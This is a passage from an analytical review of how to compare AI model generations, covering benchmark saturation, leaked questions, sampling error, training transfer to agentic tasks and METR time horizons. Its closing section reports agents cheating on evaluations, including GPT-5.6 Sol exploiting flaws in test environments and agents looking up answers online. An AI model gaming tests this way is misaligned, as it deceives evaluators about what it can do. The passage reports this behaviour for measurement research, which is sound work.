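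*Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks, comparing thinking alone with a loop in which the model got feedback on its attempts, at equal token budgets. At 1,000 tokens, thinking alone solved 60% of the tasks and the loop solved 58%. At 5,000 tokens, thinking alone solved 73% and the loop solved 93%. By 20,000 tokens, the loop solved almost everything, while thinking alone had levelled off well below that. The gap at 5,000 tokens is only three tasks, but it agrees with AISI's observation that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work.

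*Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on quantitative financial research, found that runs that used more tokens did not score higher. This is weaker evidence against giving agents more tokens than it seems, because the test compared different models, each of which determined how many tokens it used. A weak model can use many tokens without making progress, and that doesn't show whether a good model would score higher if allowed more.

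The harness can also change which model looks better. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI models with SeeAct. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons. If a developer launches a new model with a new harness, a user who keeps the old harness may see much less of the gain.

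### Saturated benchmarks

No test setting can reveal a gain if both generations already score near the top of the scale. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks. At least one company's models had scored above 80% on 27 of them. All but two of the other 25 dated from 2024 or 2025, and Deveci and Ataman thought models would probably pass 80% on many of these within a year or two.

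An 80% threshold is a loose definition of saturation, since a test can still separate models that score above it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) instead measured how closely the top models' scores bunch together. It found high or very high saturation on 29 of 60 benchmarks, according to a survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Age made surprisingly little difference. The rate was 55% among benchmarks more than five years old and 43% among those less than two years old, a gap that could be due to chance. Tests with more questions were less saturated, as expected if noise is part of the problem.

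The highest score a model can earn through correct answers alone is often below 100%. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% that way. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024. On tests that estimate a time horizon, saturation greatly widens the margin of error. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. AISI had the same problem with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which succeeded almost every time on its longest hacking tasks.

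Testers respond by replacing or trimming their benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and MMLU-Pro as legacy tests. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) also cut CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, to 40 by dropping those that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining questions and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models can still solve the other 30, they would score about 84% and 78% on the full set. Trimming would then have nearly doubled the gap in percentage points without adding evidence, because the models differ by the same four or five questions on both versions.

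*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), makes an easy test harder by scoring simple questions in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly, but got all four variants right in only 80.5% to 92.4% of groups. Much of the drop comes from requiring four correct answers, since a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would get all four right 89% of the time. Still, the stricter score separates models that have similar scores on single questions, and it is closer to what matters in a long research task.

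### Leaked questions

If a benchmark's questions and answers are in a model's training data, the model may reproduce answers it couldn't work out. If it has memorised the answers to a share L of the questions and would otherwise score p, its expected score is L + (1 − L)p. For example, a model that would score 60% without memorisation has an expected score of 64% if it has memorised a tenth of the answers.

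Leaked questions are especially likely to distort comparisons between generations. If developers trained the old model before a benchmark appeared online and the new one afterwards, only the new model's training data can include the questions. In the example above, leakage alone would produce a four-point gain. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leakage for their 12 FrontierMath problems, which come from the public part of the benchmark.

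Answers can also reach an agent during the test. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on one benchmark in which an agent located the answers online. They also discarded all their results from one harness for a customer-service benchmark, because its built-in examples included questions from the test itself. (Models sometimes cheat deliberately, which is a separate problem.)

From June to August 2026, FutureSearch ran a forecasting test with fresh questions to look for leakage. Models predicted the outcomes of 2,386 questions using only web pages from before a fixed date in late April or May, and FutureSearch scored the forecasts once the real outcomes were known. Claude Opus 5 had a Brier score of 0.120 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had 0.132 (lower is better). However, Opus 5's training data ran until May, four months later than Opus 4.8's, so Opus 5 could have seen some of the outcomes.

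FutureSearch therefore checked whether Opus 5 seemed to lead because it remembered outcomes. It asked the model about five hard-to-guess events from May, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby, and the model got none right. Leaked outcomes should have helped most on questions that resolved soonest after the training data ended, but Opus 5's advantage was smaller on those than on questions that resolved six weeks later. Opus 5 made fewer near-certain forecasts than most rivals, and in its largest wins it relied on sources that every model could read. FutureSearch found no leakage, though it could not rule out that knowing more recent news helped Opus 5 search better.

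That result is weak evidence about exam questions that have been online for years. A rough check on older material comes from Artificial Analysis, which removed public and saturated questions from its factual-knowledge test, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Scores fell by an average of 2 points (median 0.6). Dropping easy questions would lower scores even without leaks, so memorised public questions probably weren't raising scores much. The same may not be true of other benchmarks. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on private questions or answers.

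### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its designers could have asked. If a model gets a fraction p of n questions right, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

A score of 80% on 200 questions has a margin of error of plus or minus 5.5 points. If two models answered separate sets of 200 questions, the margin on the difference between two such scores is about 7.8 points, so a 3-point gain could easily be noise. Reducing that margin to 3 points would require almost 1,400 questions for each model.

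Many agentic benchmarks are far smaller because each task is expensive. Terminal-Bench-Science has only 70 tasks, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 63% has a margin of error of about 11 points, and its four-point lead over Opus 5.5 is weak evidence that it is better. Running each task several times reduces the error from random variation between runs, but it doesn't make the 70 tasks more representative of science.

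Testers can do better by giving both models the same questions and counting only those on which the results differ. A rise from 160 to 166 correct answers out of 200 could mean that the new model fixed six errors and made no new ones, or that it fixed 26 and made 20 new ones. If the models were equally good, a gap of at least six would arise by chance only about 3% of the time in the first case, but almost half the time in the second. The second case is realistic, as AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

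Comparing two models on the same questions can show a difference that is unclear from their separate scores. In FutureSearch's forecasting test, the intervals for Opus 5 (0.113 to 0.128) and Opus 4.8 (0.125 to 0.139) overlap slightly. But on the questions that both models answered, Opus 5 was better by 0.011, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

### A launch compared with an independent test

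Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and lists achievements such as formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A list of successes, however impressive, can't show how often the model fails at similar jobs. Fable 5.2's large gain on the Remote Labor Index came from runs at high effort. Less than an hour after the announcement, Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported record scores and a 20% price cut.

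Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model 65 on the firm's Intelligence Index. This score isn't directly comparable with the 66 that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reported for Fable 5.1 in September, because Artificial Analysis replaced several of the index's tests in October. When the firm introduced the new version, Opus 5.5 was in first place with 58, so Fable 5.1 can't have scored more than that. Fable 5.2 therefore gained at least seven points, which independently confirms a substantial improvement.

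Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 per task on the new index and Fable 5.2 cost $26.54, even though Anthropic had cut its token prices by 20%. This suggests that Fable 5.2 used at least twice as many tokens, and some of the improvement may come from that extra computation. Running Fable 5.2 at an effort level that costs about $13 per task would help show how much. Effort can matter more than a change of generation. Opus 5.5 scores 35 on this index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much.

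Scores rose 23 points on the Remote Labor Index and seven or more on the Intelligence Index. The two indexes cover different work at different effort levels, so neither figure can be taken as the true gain. For the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis ran its tests at maximum effort and gave equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. It ran some of the tests, including those for coding and physics, in its own harness.

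Developers also decide which scores to publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Saturation is an obvious reason, but a company could also omit a test because it is expensive or the result is unflattering, and outsiders can't tell which. Deveci and Ataman found that companies often reported different sets of benchmarks even for their own successive models.

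Reporting only the best test results can make a new model look better than an old one when it isn't. Suppose a company runs 20 tests of 200 questions each on two equally good models that both score about 80%. If the errors are independent, the new model's largest apparent gain will average about 7.5 percentage points. A launch table that includes only the best few results would seem to show steady progress.

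### What a comparison of two generations needs

The same tester should run both models on the same questions and publish the result for each question, so that readers can calculate a paired margin of error. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a wide range of token budgets instead of at a single limit. If a model is still improving at the largest budget, its score is a lower bound. Readers also need to know the effort level, the number of attempts, how the tester combined those attempts into a score, and whether the model received any feedback.

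Testing both models with the same harness removes one difference between their tests, but that harness may suit one model better. A second comparison, with each model using the harness its developer recommends, is therefore worth adding. Readers need the models' training cutoffs and the date the questions became public to judge the risk of leakage. The tester should choose the benchmarks before seeing the results and report all of them.

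The most useful test budget depends on what the results are for. A laboratory choosing a model for routine analysis should compare the two generations at equal cost per task, while a government assessing what a well-funded attacker could do should look at results from the largest budgets.

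## Experiments on whether trained reasoning carries over to agents

Comparisons of released models can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, so researchers have trained copies of a single model on different kinds of task and compared them on tasks that none of them had been trained on. Most of these experiments use models that are much smaller than frontier models and whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download.

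### Training on mathematics

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a small model (1.5 billion weights), each on 40,000 problems from a single area: mathematics, programming or general knowledge. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 percentage points on mathematics tests and lost an average of 1.8 points on all other tests. Its programming scores rose, so the loss came from the knowledge questions, which covered fields such as medicine, law and finance.

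Hu and colleagues' explanation is that mathematics and programming both proceed by exact steps, while legal and medical questions call for judgement about loosely connected facts. This may be right, but some of the results don't fit it neatly. When they repeated the mathematics training on a different model with 3 billion weights, that model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. The copy trained on knowledge questions got better at mathematics and worse at knowledge questions, which similarity between tasks can't explain.

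These were all exam questions, with no tools and no environment. Reasoning practice alone seems to prepare a model poorly for work as an agent. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model first trained on hard reasoning problems without any examples of tool use. Its developers then gave it and a rival Qwen model the same short agent training, and their model did much worse on most agentic benchmarks. The two models differed in other ways too, so a second comparison is more informative. The developers pretrained one version of their own model with agentic data and another without, then trained both the same way afterwards. The version with agentic data trained more stably and reached higher performance.

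Training on mathematics may still help when combined with other training. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026), mathematics training produced most of the improvement on seven general reasoning tests, and adding games raised the average further. On two simulated agent tasks, household chores and online shopping, the best of four training set-ups combined mathematics with games and rewarded individual steps. Games, like agent tasks, involve many steps and feedback from an environment, so this result doesn't show that mathematics made the model a better agent.

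### The same problem inside an environment

Researchers at Amazon report in *Portable Reasoning* that a model could solve a problem in plain text but fail when the same problem appeared on a web page. The web versions of standard tests required the model to read the question from the page, click on a box and type the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was high in text but fell sharply on the web page. The model tended to describe the box and say that it would type an answer, without working the answer out.

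Amazon then used reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics questions presented this way, with a reward only for submitting the right answer. The gap between text and web-page scores shrank sharply. Scores also rose on a web-page version of MMLU, which covers subjects such as history, law and biology, although the training had included only mathematics.

Amazon published no figures. The model may have improved because it learned to reason while it acts, as Amazon believes, or mainly because it learned to use the pages, which work in much the same way for both subjects. Training another copy on the same pages with trivial questions would help show which explanation is right. If that copy's MMLU scores rose just as much, reasoning practice would explain little of the improvement.

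A web page adds only clicking and typing to a problem, but a researcher also has to find the relevant facts. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GSM-Agent* by separating the facts in each GSM8K problem from the question and having a language model write each fact into its own document. The agent sees only the question and has a search tool that returns five documents at a time from a store of 32,315. To work out how much Alice spent on ice cream and a book, for example, it would have to find a document for each purchase. Zhu and colleagues kept only the problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, could solve when given the right documents.

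| Model | Correct answers | Searches per problem | Found every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 13.3 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 10.0 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 7.4 | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 53% | 7.2 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 2.9 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 1.9 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 0.9 | 8% |

GPT-5 scored about 33 points lower than it did with the facts supplied, and DeepSeek-V3 about 80 points lower. Each score comes from samples of 100 problems, too few to make the difference between o3 and GPT-5 meaningful. Every model failed on the same 12% of the problems. Some of those may be faulty, in which case o3's score of 68% slightly understates its ability. GPT-5 is the newest model tested, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

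Reasoning skill doesn't explain the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong reasoning model, yet it scored 18 points below Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote only about 100 tokens per search. Gemini usually stopped after three searches. But searching more wasn't enough by itself. When Zhu and colleagues told three weaker models to continue each time they tried to stop, accuracy barely improved.

Zhu and colleagues sorted the documents into 250 topics and matched every search to the nearest topic. Models that returned more often to a topic they had left were much more accurate. Trying new topics was only weakly related to accuracy, and searching the same topic several times in a row was associated with lower accuracy. Returning to a topic makes sense when, for example, an agent learns that the book cost twice as much as the ice cream and realises that it still needs the price of the ice cream.

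This is a correlation, so Zhu and colleagues also gave four models a tool that encouraged them to revisit earlier searches. Such tools usually raised accuracy, and the strategies that increased revisiting most tended to help most. For two of the models, though, a simple instruction to think more worked about as well. Revisiting may therefore partly result from something more basic, such as keeping track of which facts are still missing.

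### Training on agentic tasks

Training on agentic tasks may carry over to other agentic work better than training on reasoning does. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 122 billion weights on 363 office-style tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use, and none of the tasks involved software engineering. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the result.

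| Test | Before | After | Points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks of the training kind | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 | 1.23 |
| Toolathlon (tasks across many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 | 0.49 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 | 0.32 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 | 0.22 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 | 0.14 |
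| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 | 0.11 |

(Surge AI's first account of the experiment gave the held-out gain as 17.3 points.)

The held-out tasks were new to the model, but they had the same tools, kind of automatic grader and general format as the training tasks. An agent that had only learned the quirks of this environment would improve on these tasks but not on outside tests. The gap between the held-out gain and the outside gains is therefore a rough measure of how much of the improvement was specific to the environment. The outside gains average 5.4 points, about a third of the held-out gain. They average about a fifth of it in log-odds, which allow for the tests' different starting points, so most of the improvement didn't carry over by either measure.

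These fractions are very uncertain. The number of held-out tasks solved rose from 4 to 11 out of 40, with a margin of error of about 17 points. Toolathlon had the largest outside gain, but it shares some tools with the training tasks. The best evidence of transfer is SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 tasks and covers a subject that the training left out. Its 5.8-point gain is larger than the margin of error of about 4 points, although a second training run might have turned out differently.

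The trained model also worked differently on those software tasks. It ran a formal test in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and added an average of 112 lines of code instead of 416. Mehta and colleagues think it had learned general habits, such as checking the result that later work depends on. Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause, because the model first learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, another company's model, and may have picked up good habits from them. Mehta and colleagues did not design the experiment to separate the effects of the two stages. They also gave weak attempts a minimum reward for calling tools, using several different ones and finishing normally, so some of the improvement in finishing tasks came directly from that reward.

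Transfer was weaker when the training covered only one environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small models (3 and 7 billion weights) in one of five simulated settings and tested them in all five. The 7-billion-weight models gained 41 points on average in the setting they were trained in and 3.4 points in the others. Learning to search the web for answers raised success at online shopping from 29% to 47%, probably because both tasks require good search queries. Training in a grid world called BabyAI lowered shopping success from 29% to 10%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on the list.

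The Surge AI model plausibly did better because its training was broader, and Xi and colleagues got better overall results by training on several settings. But the Surge AI model was also far larger and had a stronger model to imitate.

Developers of larger models report different results on how far training on code carries over. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on a wide range of artificial tasks for agents improved results on three outside tests of tool use, while reinforcement learning limited to code and search did not. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that training on software tasks also improved mathematics, general reasoning and other agentic work. But it describes a training set that also included terminal work, web development and general tool use, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

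The MiMo result also shows that training on agentic tasks can improve reasoning. Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, found the same with another model, which gained 5.7 points on a test of professional reasoning without tools after training on agentic tasks. If both kinds of test score rise when a developer adds agentic training, that training may explain part of a new generation's reasoning gain, and better reasoning isn't always the cause of better performance as an agent.

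### How small gains per step compound

If better reasoning makes every step slightly more reliable, the effect on a long task can be large, as in the earlier example with 20 steps. In general, if a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p whatever happened on the others, the chance of completing it is

P(success) = pⁿ

For 100 steps, 99% accuracy per step gives a 37% chance of success and 99.9% gives 90%. The formula can also give the longest task that an agent completes at a chosen success rate, s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives

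n = ln s / ln p

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. When errors are rare, the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing is approximately 0.69 / (1 − p), where p is its success rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that number. A rise of one percentage point on a benchmark of single steps, from 98% to 99%, would therefore double the length of task the agent can complete at the same success rate.

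In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. They measured the effect with a simple task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to words, then a list of words whose numbers it has to look up and add. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words at once with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

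If the steps are independent, GPT-5's result implies about 99.990% accuracy per step and Claude Sonnet 4's about 99.948%. This difference of 0.04 percentage points is too small for any ordinary benchmark to detect, but here it corresponds to a fivefold difference in task length.

### Errors that cause or reveal other errors

The steps of a real task are rarely independent, partly because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its 100-step tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it completes 57% of the tasks, compared with the 37% that the formula predicts.

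Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models one word per turn and asked them to keep a running total without writing out any reasoning. The best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first turn. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have had a 50% chance of reaching turn 69 without a mistake. Its actual chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

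To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. Even when they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Length affected larger models less, but their own earlier errors still made them less accurate.

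Reasoning models did not have this problem. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is some of the most direct evidence that reasoning helps with long tasks, but training may not be the whole explanation. The models worked out each turn afresh, without seeing their reasoning from earlier turns. Removing earlier turns from the record also helped models without thinking, so a better harness might provide some of the same benefit.

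An agent can do better than pⁿ if it corrects its mistakes. If it fixes a fraction c of them before they do any harm, its error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). An agent with 99% accuracy that fixes nine in ten of its errors is as reliable as one with 99.9% accuracy that fixes none, and completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks. Learning to check its work could therefore improve an agent's reliability as much as a tenfold reduction in mistakes.

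Training can improve this skill. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) trained agents on examples in which a model corrected a failed action after feedback from the environment. These agents did better on unfamiliar tasks than agents trained with earlier methods. The Surge AI model ran extra software tests, which also suggests that training can help.

But agents are still unreliable judges of their own work. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, asking models to verify their answers did not fully prevent repeated errors. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents given several attempts often produced a correct one but failed to choose it. In Xi and colleagues' analysis, confirmation bias, in which the agent stuck to a conclusion without checking it further, caused more than a tenth of failures in every setting.

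An agent can even spot a mistake and still make it later. Surge AI describes a scheduling task that allowed only second-year courses. Before training, the model correctly rejected a first-year statistics course, then added the same course while fixing an overloaded semester. The independence formula doesn't account for this kind of failure, because the agent got the step right the first time.

### Research skills that remain untested

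The experiments support the narrow claim that reasoning training helps models carry out a known procedure over many steps, and that practice in mathematics can improve their programming. Amazon's result suggests that reasoning training also helps models reason while they operate a web page. The evidence that agents learn to check their work and keep to a goal comes mainly from training on agentic tasks.

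All of these tasks came with a question and a way to recognise success, and Sinha and colleagues also supplied the plan. None of the experiments trained a model on reasoning alone and then measured whether it chose better research questions, designed more informative experiments or drew sounder conclusions from ambiguous results. Small models may also be a poor guide, because a skill that doesn't carry over in a model with 7 billion weights might carry over in a frontier model.

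Developers have little commercial reason to run the missing experiment, since they can train models for research directly. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on about 8,000 artificial tasks in finding facts, citing sources and writing reports. Their models, with at most 35 billion weights, came close to leading commercial research agents on eight benchmarks and sometimes beat them.

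## Tasks timed against human experts

Released frontier models have had both reasoning and agentic training, and their usefulness depends on how well the two work together on a whole task. METR measures this with time horizons, which it calculates from tasks it has given to both agents and human experts. The 50% horizon, the length of task an agent has an even chance of completing, was about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

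### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people from a few seconds to more than 16 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it times the tasks by hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent and are asked to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours would make it a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

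The agent then makes six attempts at each task, within limits on tokens and time. METR checks the attempts for cheating and fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same kind of formula, with log₂ h as the capability and log₂ t as the difficulty, but METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

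Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. Over the three doublings from 1.5 to 12 hours, the odds of success fall from 4:1 (80%) to 1:1 (50%). Each doubling therefore divides the odds by the cube root of 4, about 1.59, which makes β about 0.46. A 48-hour task is two doublings beyond 12 hours, so the odds are 1 / 1.59², or about 0.40, and the agent has a 28% chance of completing it. The same curve gives a 93% chance of completing a 15-minute task.

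METR gave these two horizons for the best public models of February and March 2026 in its Frontier Risk Report that May, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that also draws on METR's data file. The 95% intervals were 5 to 61 hours for the 12-hour horizon and 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes for the 1.5-hour one. The horizons seem to belong to different models, since Claude Opus 4.6 had the 12-hour horizon and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the 1.5-hour one. Based on each model's own curve, Opus 4.6 would complete 30% of 48-hour tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro would complete 13%.

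The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is the time human experts need, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, and an agent's chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

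### Growth since the March 2025 paper

METR introduced the measure in a March 2025 paper, using 170 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest 50% horizon, at 59 minutes, and the record had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

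The new tasks changed the measured pace of progress:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The first row uses the original results for models before GPT-4, which METR did not retest.) Measured growth since 2023 is faster on the new set because older models did worse on it and recent ones did better. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Both sets show faster growth in recent years, but how much faster depends on which tasks METR included.

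The next table gives the values Metavert took from METR's data file in October 2026. The last column is calculated from the two horizons using the formula above.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025) | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) | 44% |
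| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 2026) | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) | 44% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Apr 2026) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) | 65% |

Large changes in the horizon correspond to moderate changes in success rate. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 3.5 times as long as Opus 4.5's, but its success rate on an eight-hour task is 65%, compared with 41% for Opus 4.5. Progress from one release to the next is also less regular than the long-run trend suggests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had slightly shorter horizons than GPT-5.2, although the intervals are far too wide to conclude that it was worse.

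Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The shorter 80% horizon may be due more to the curve than to lower reliability. According to a METR note on the method's limits by one of the 2025 paper's main authors, the curve has only two parameters, so extra successes on very long tasks make it flatter. This can lower the 80% horizon even if the agent is no worse at shorter tasks.

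METR described Mythos Preview's horizon as at least 16 hours, the upper end of what it could measure, because only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR now warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable. Models reached this limit sooner than people close to the work expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts Cotra's January prediction that the record would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, after METR had measured Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this was far too low. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, though it solved only four reliably.

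### Longer tasks in the November 2026 update

METR released new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that take people far longer than those in the earlier set, and some that are more open-ended. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that they found some capabilities still growing exponentially. Models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. Continued growth on a set with much longer tasks makes it less likely that the earlier trend came from quirks of the earlier set.

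METR's original paper gave a doubling time of seven months. Newsroom America gives four months for the original chart, which is close to the 131 days in Time Horizon 1.1 for models since 2023. The original paper's trend implied a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. Starting from Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours, the horizon would reach 167 hours around January 2028 if it doubled every 196 days, or around June 2027 if it doubled every 131 days. These dates assume that every doubling takes the same amount of time, which METR has little data to test. In one well-known forecasting model, changing the assumption about whether doublings get easier moves the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

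Some forecasters estimate the horizons of newer models from their ECI scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticises one such estimate, which puts the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Mythos Preview's was 3.1 hours in April, so the record would have had to double about every 47 days. ECI scores predicted the horizons of earlier models well, but for much shorter tasks, and a jump this large is more likely to be an error in converting ECI scores to horizons than a real change.

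METR also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In a summary dated 9 November, METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, in which the agent speeds up the training of a small language model on a limited budget. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR approved it. The evidence supports an improvement between generations but doesn't measure its size in hours.

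### When agents cheat

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the agent exploits a fault in the test environment, or uses a method the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its usual harness. The model's horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

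| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Discard | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | outside the reliable range |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of at least 24. At a doubling time of 131 days, that is about 20 months of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

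Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the horizon too short, because the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no results on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.

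METR therefore judged the model instead by the long-term trend and further benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. These suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. Its ECI score, about two points below the trend line, also suggests this.

Cheating affected other models too. According to Metavert, the Frontier Risk Report found that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. If an agent seems to succeed half the time and 16% of those successes are false, its real success rate is 42%. On the curve in the earlier example, that gap corresponds to a 1.6-fold difference in task length. The true share of false successes could be higher, since METR's reviewers mostly examine attempts that a language model, a keyword search or a colleague has flagged.

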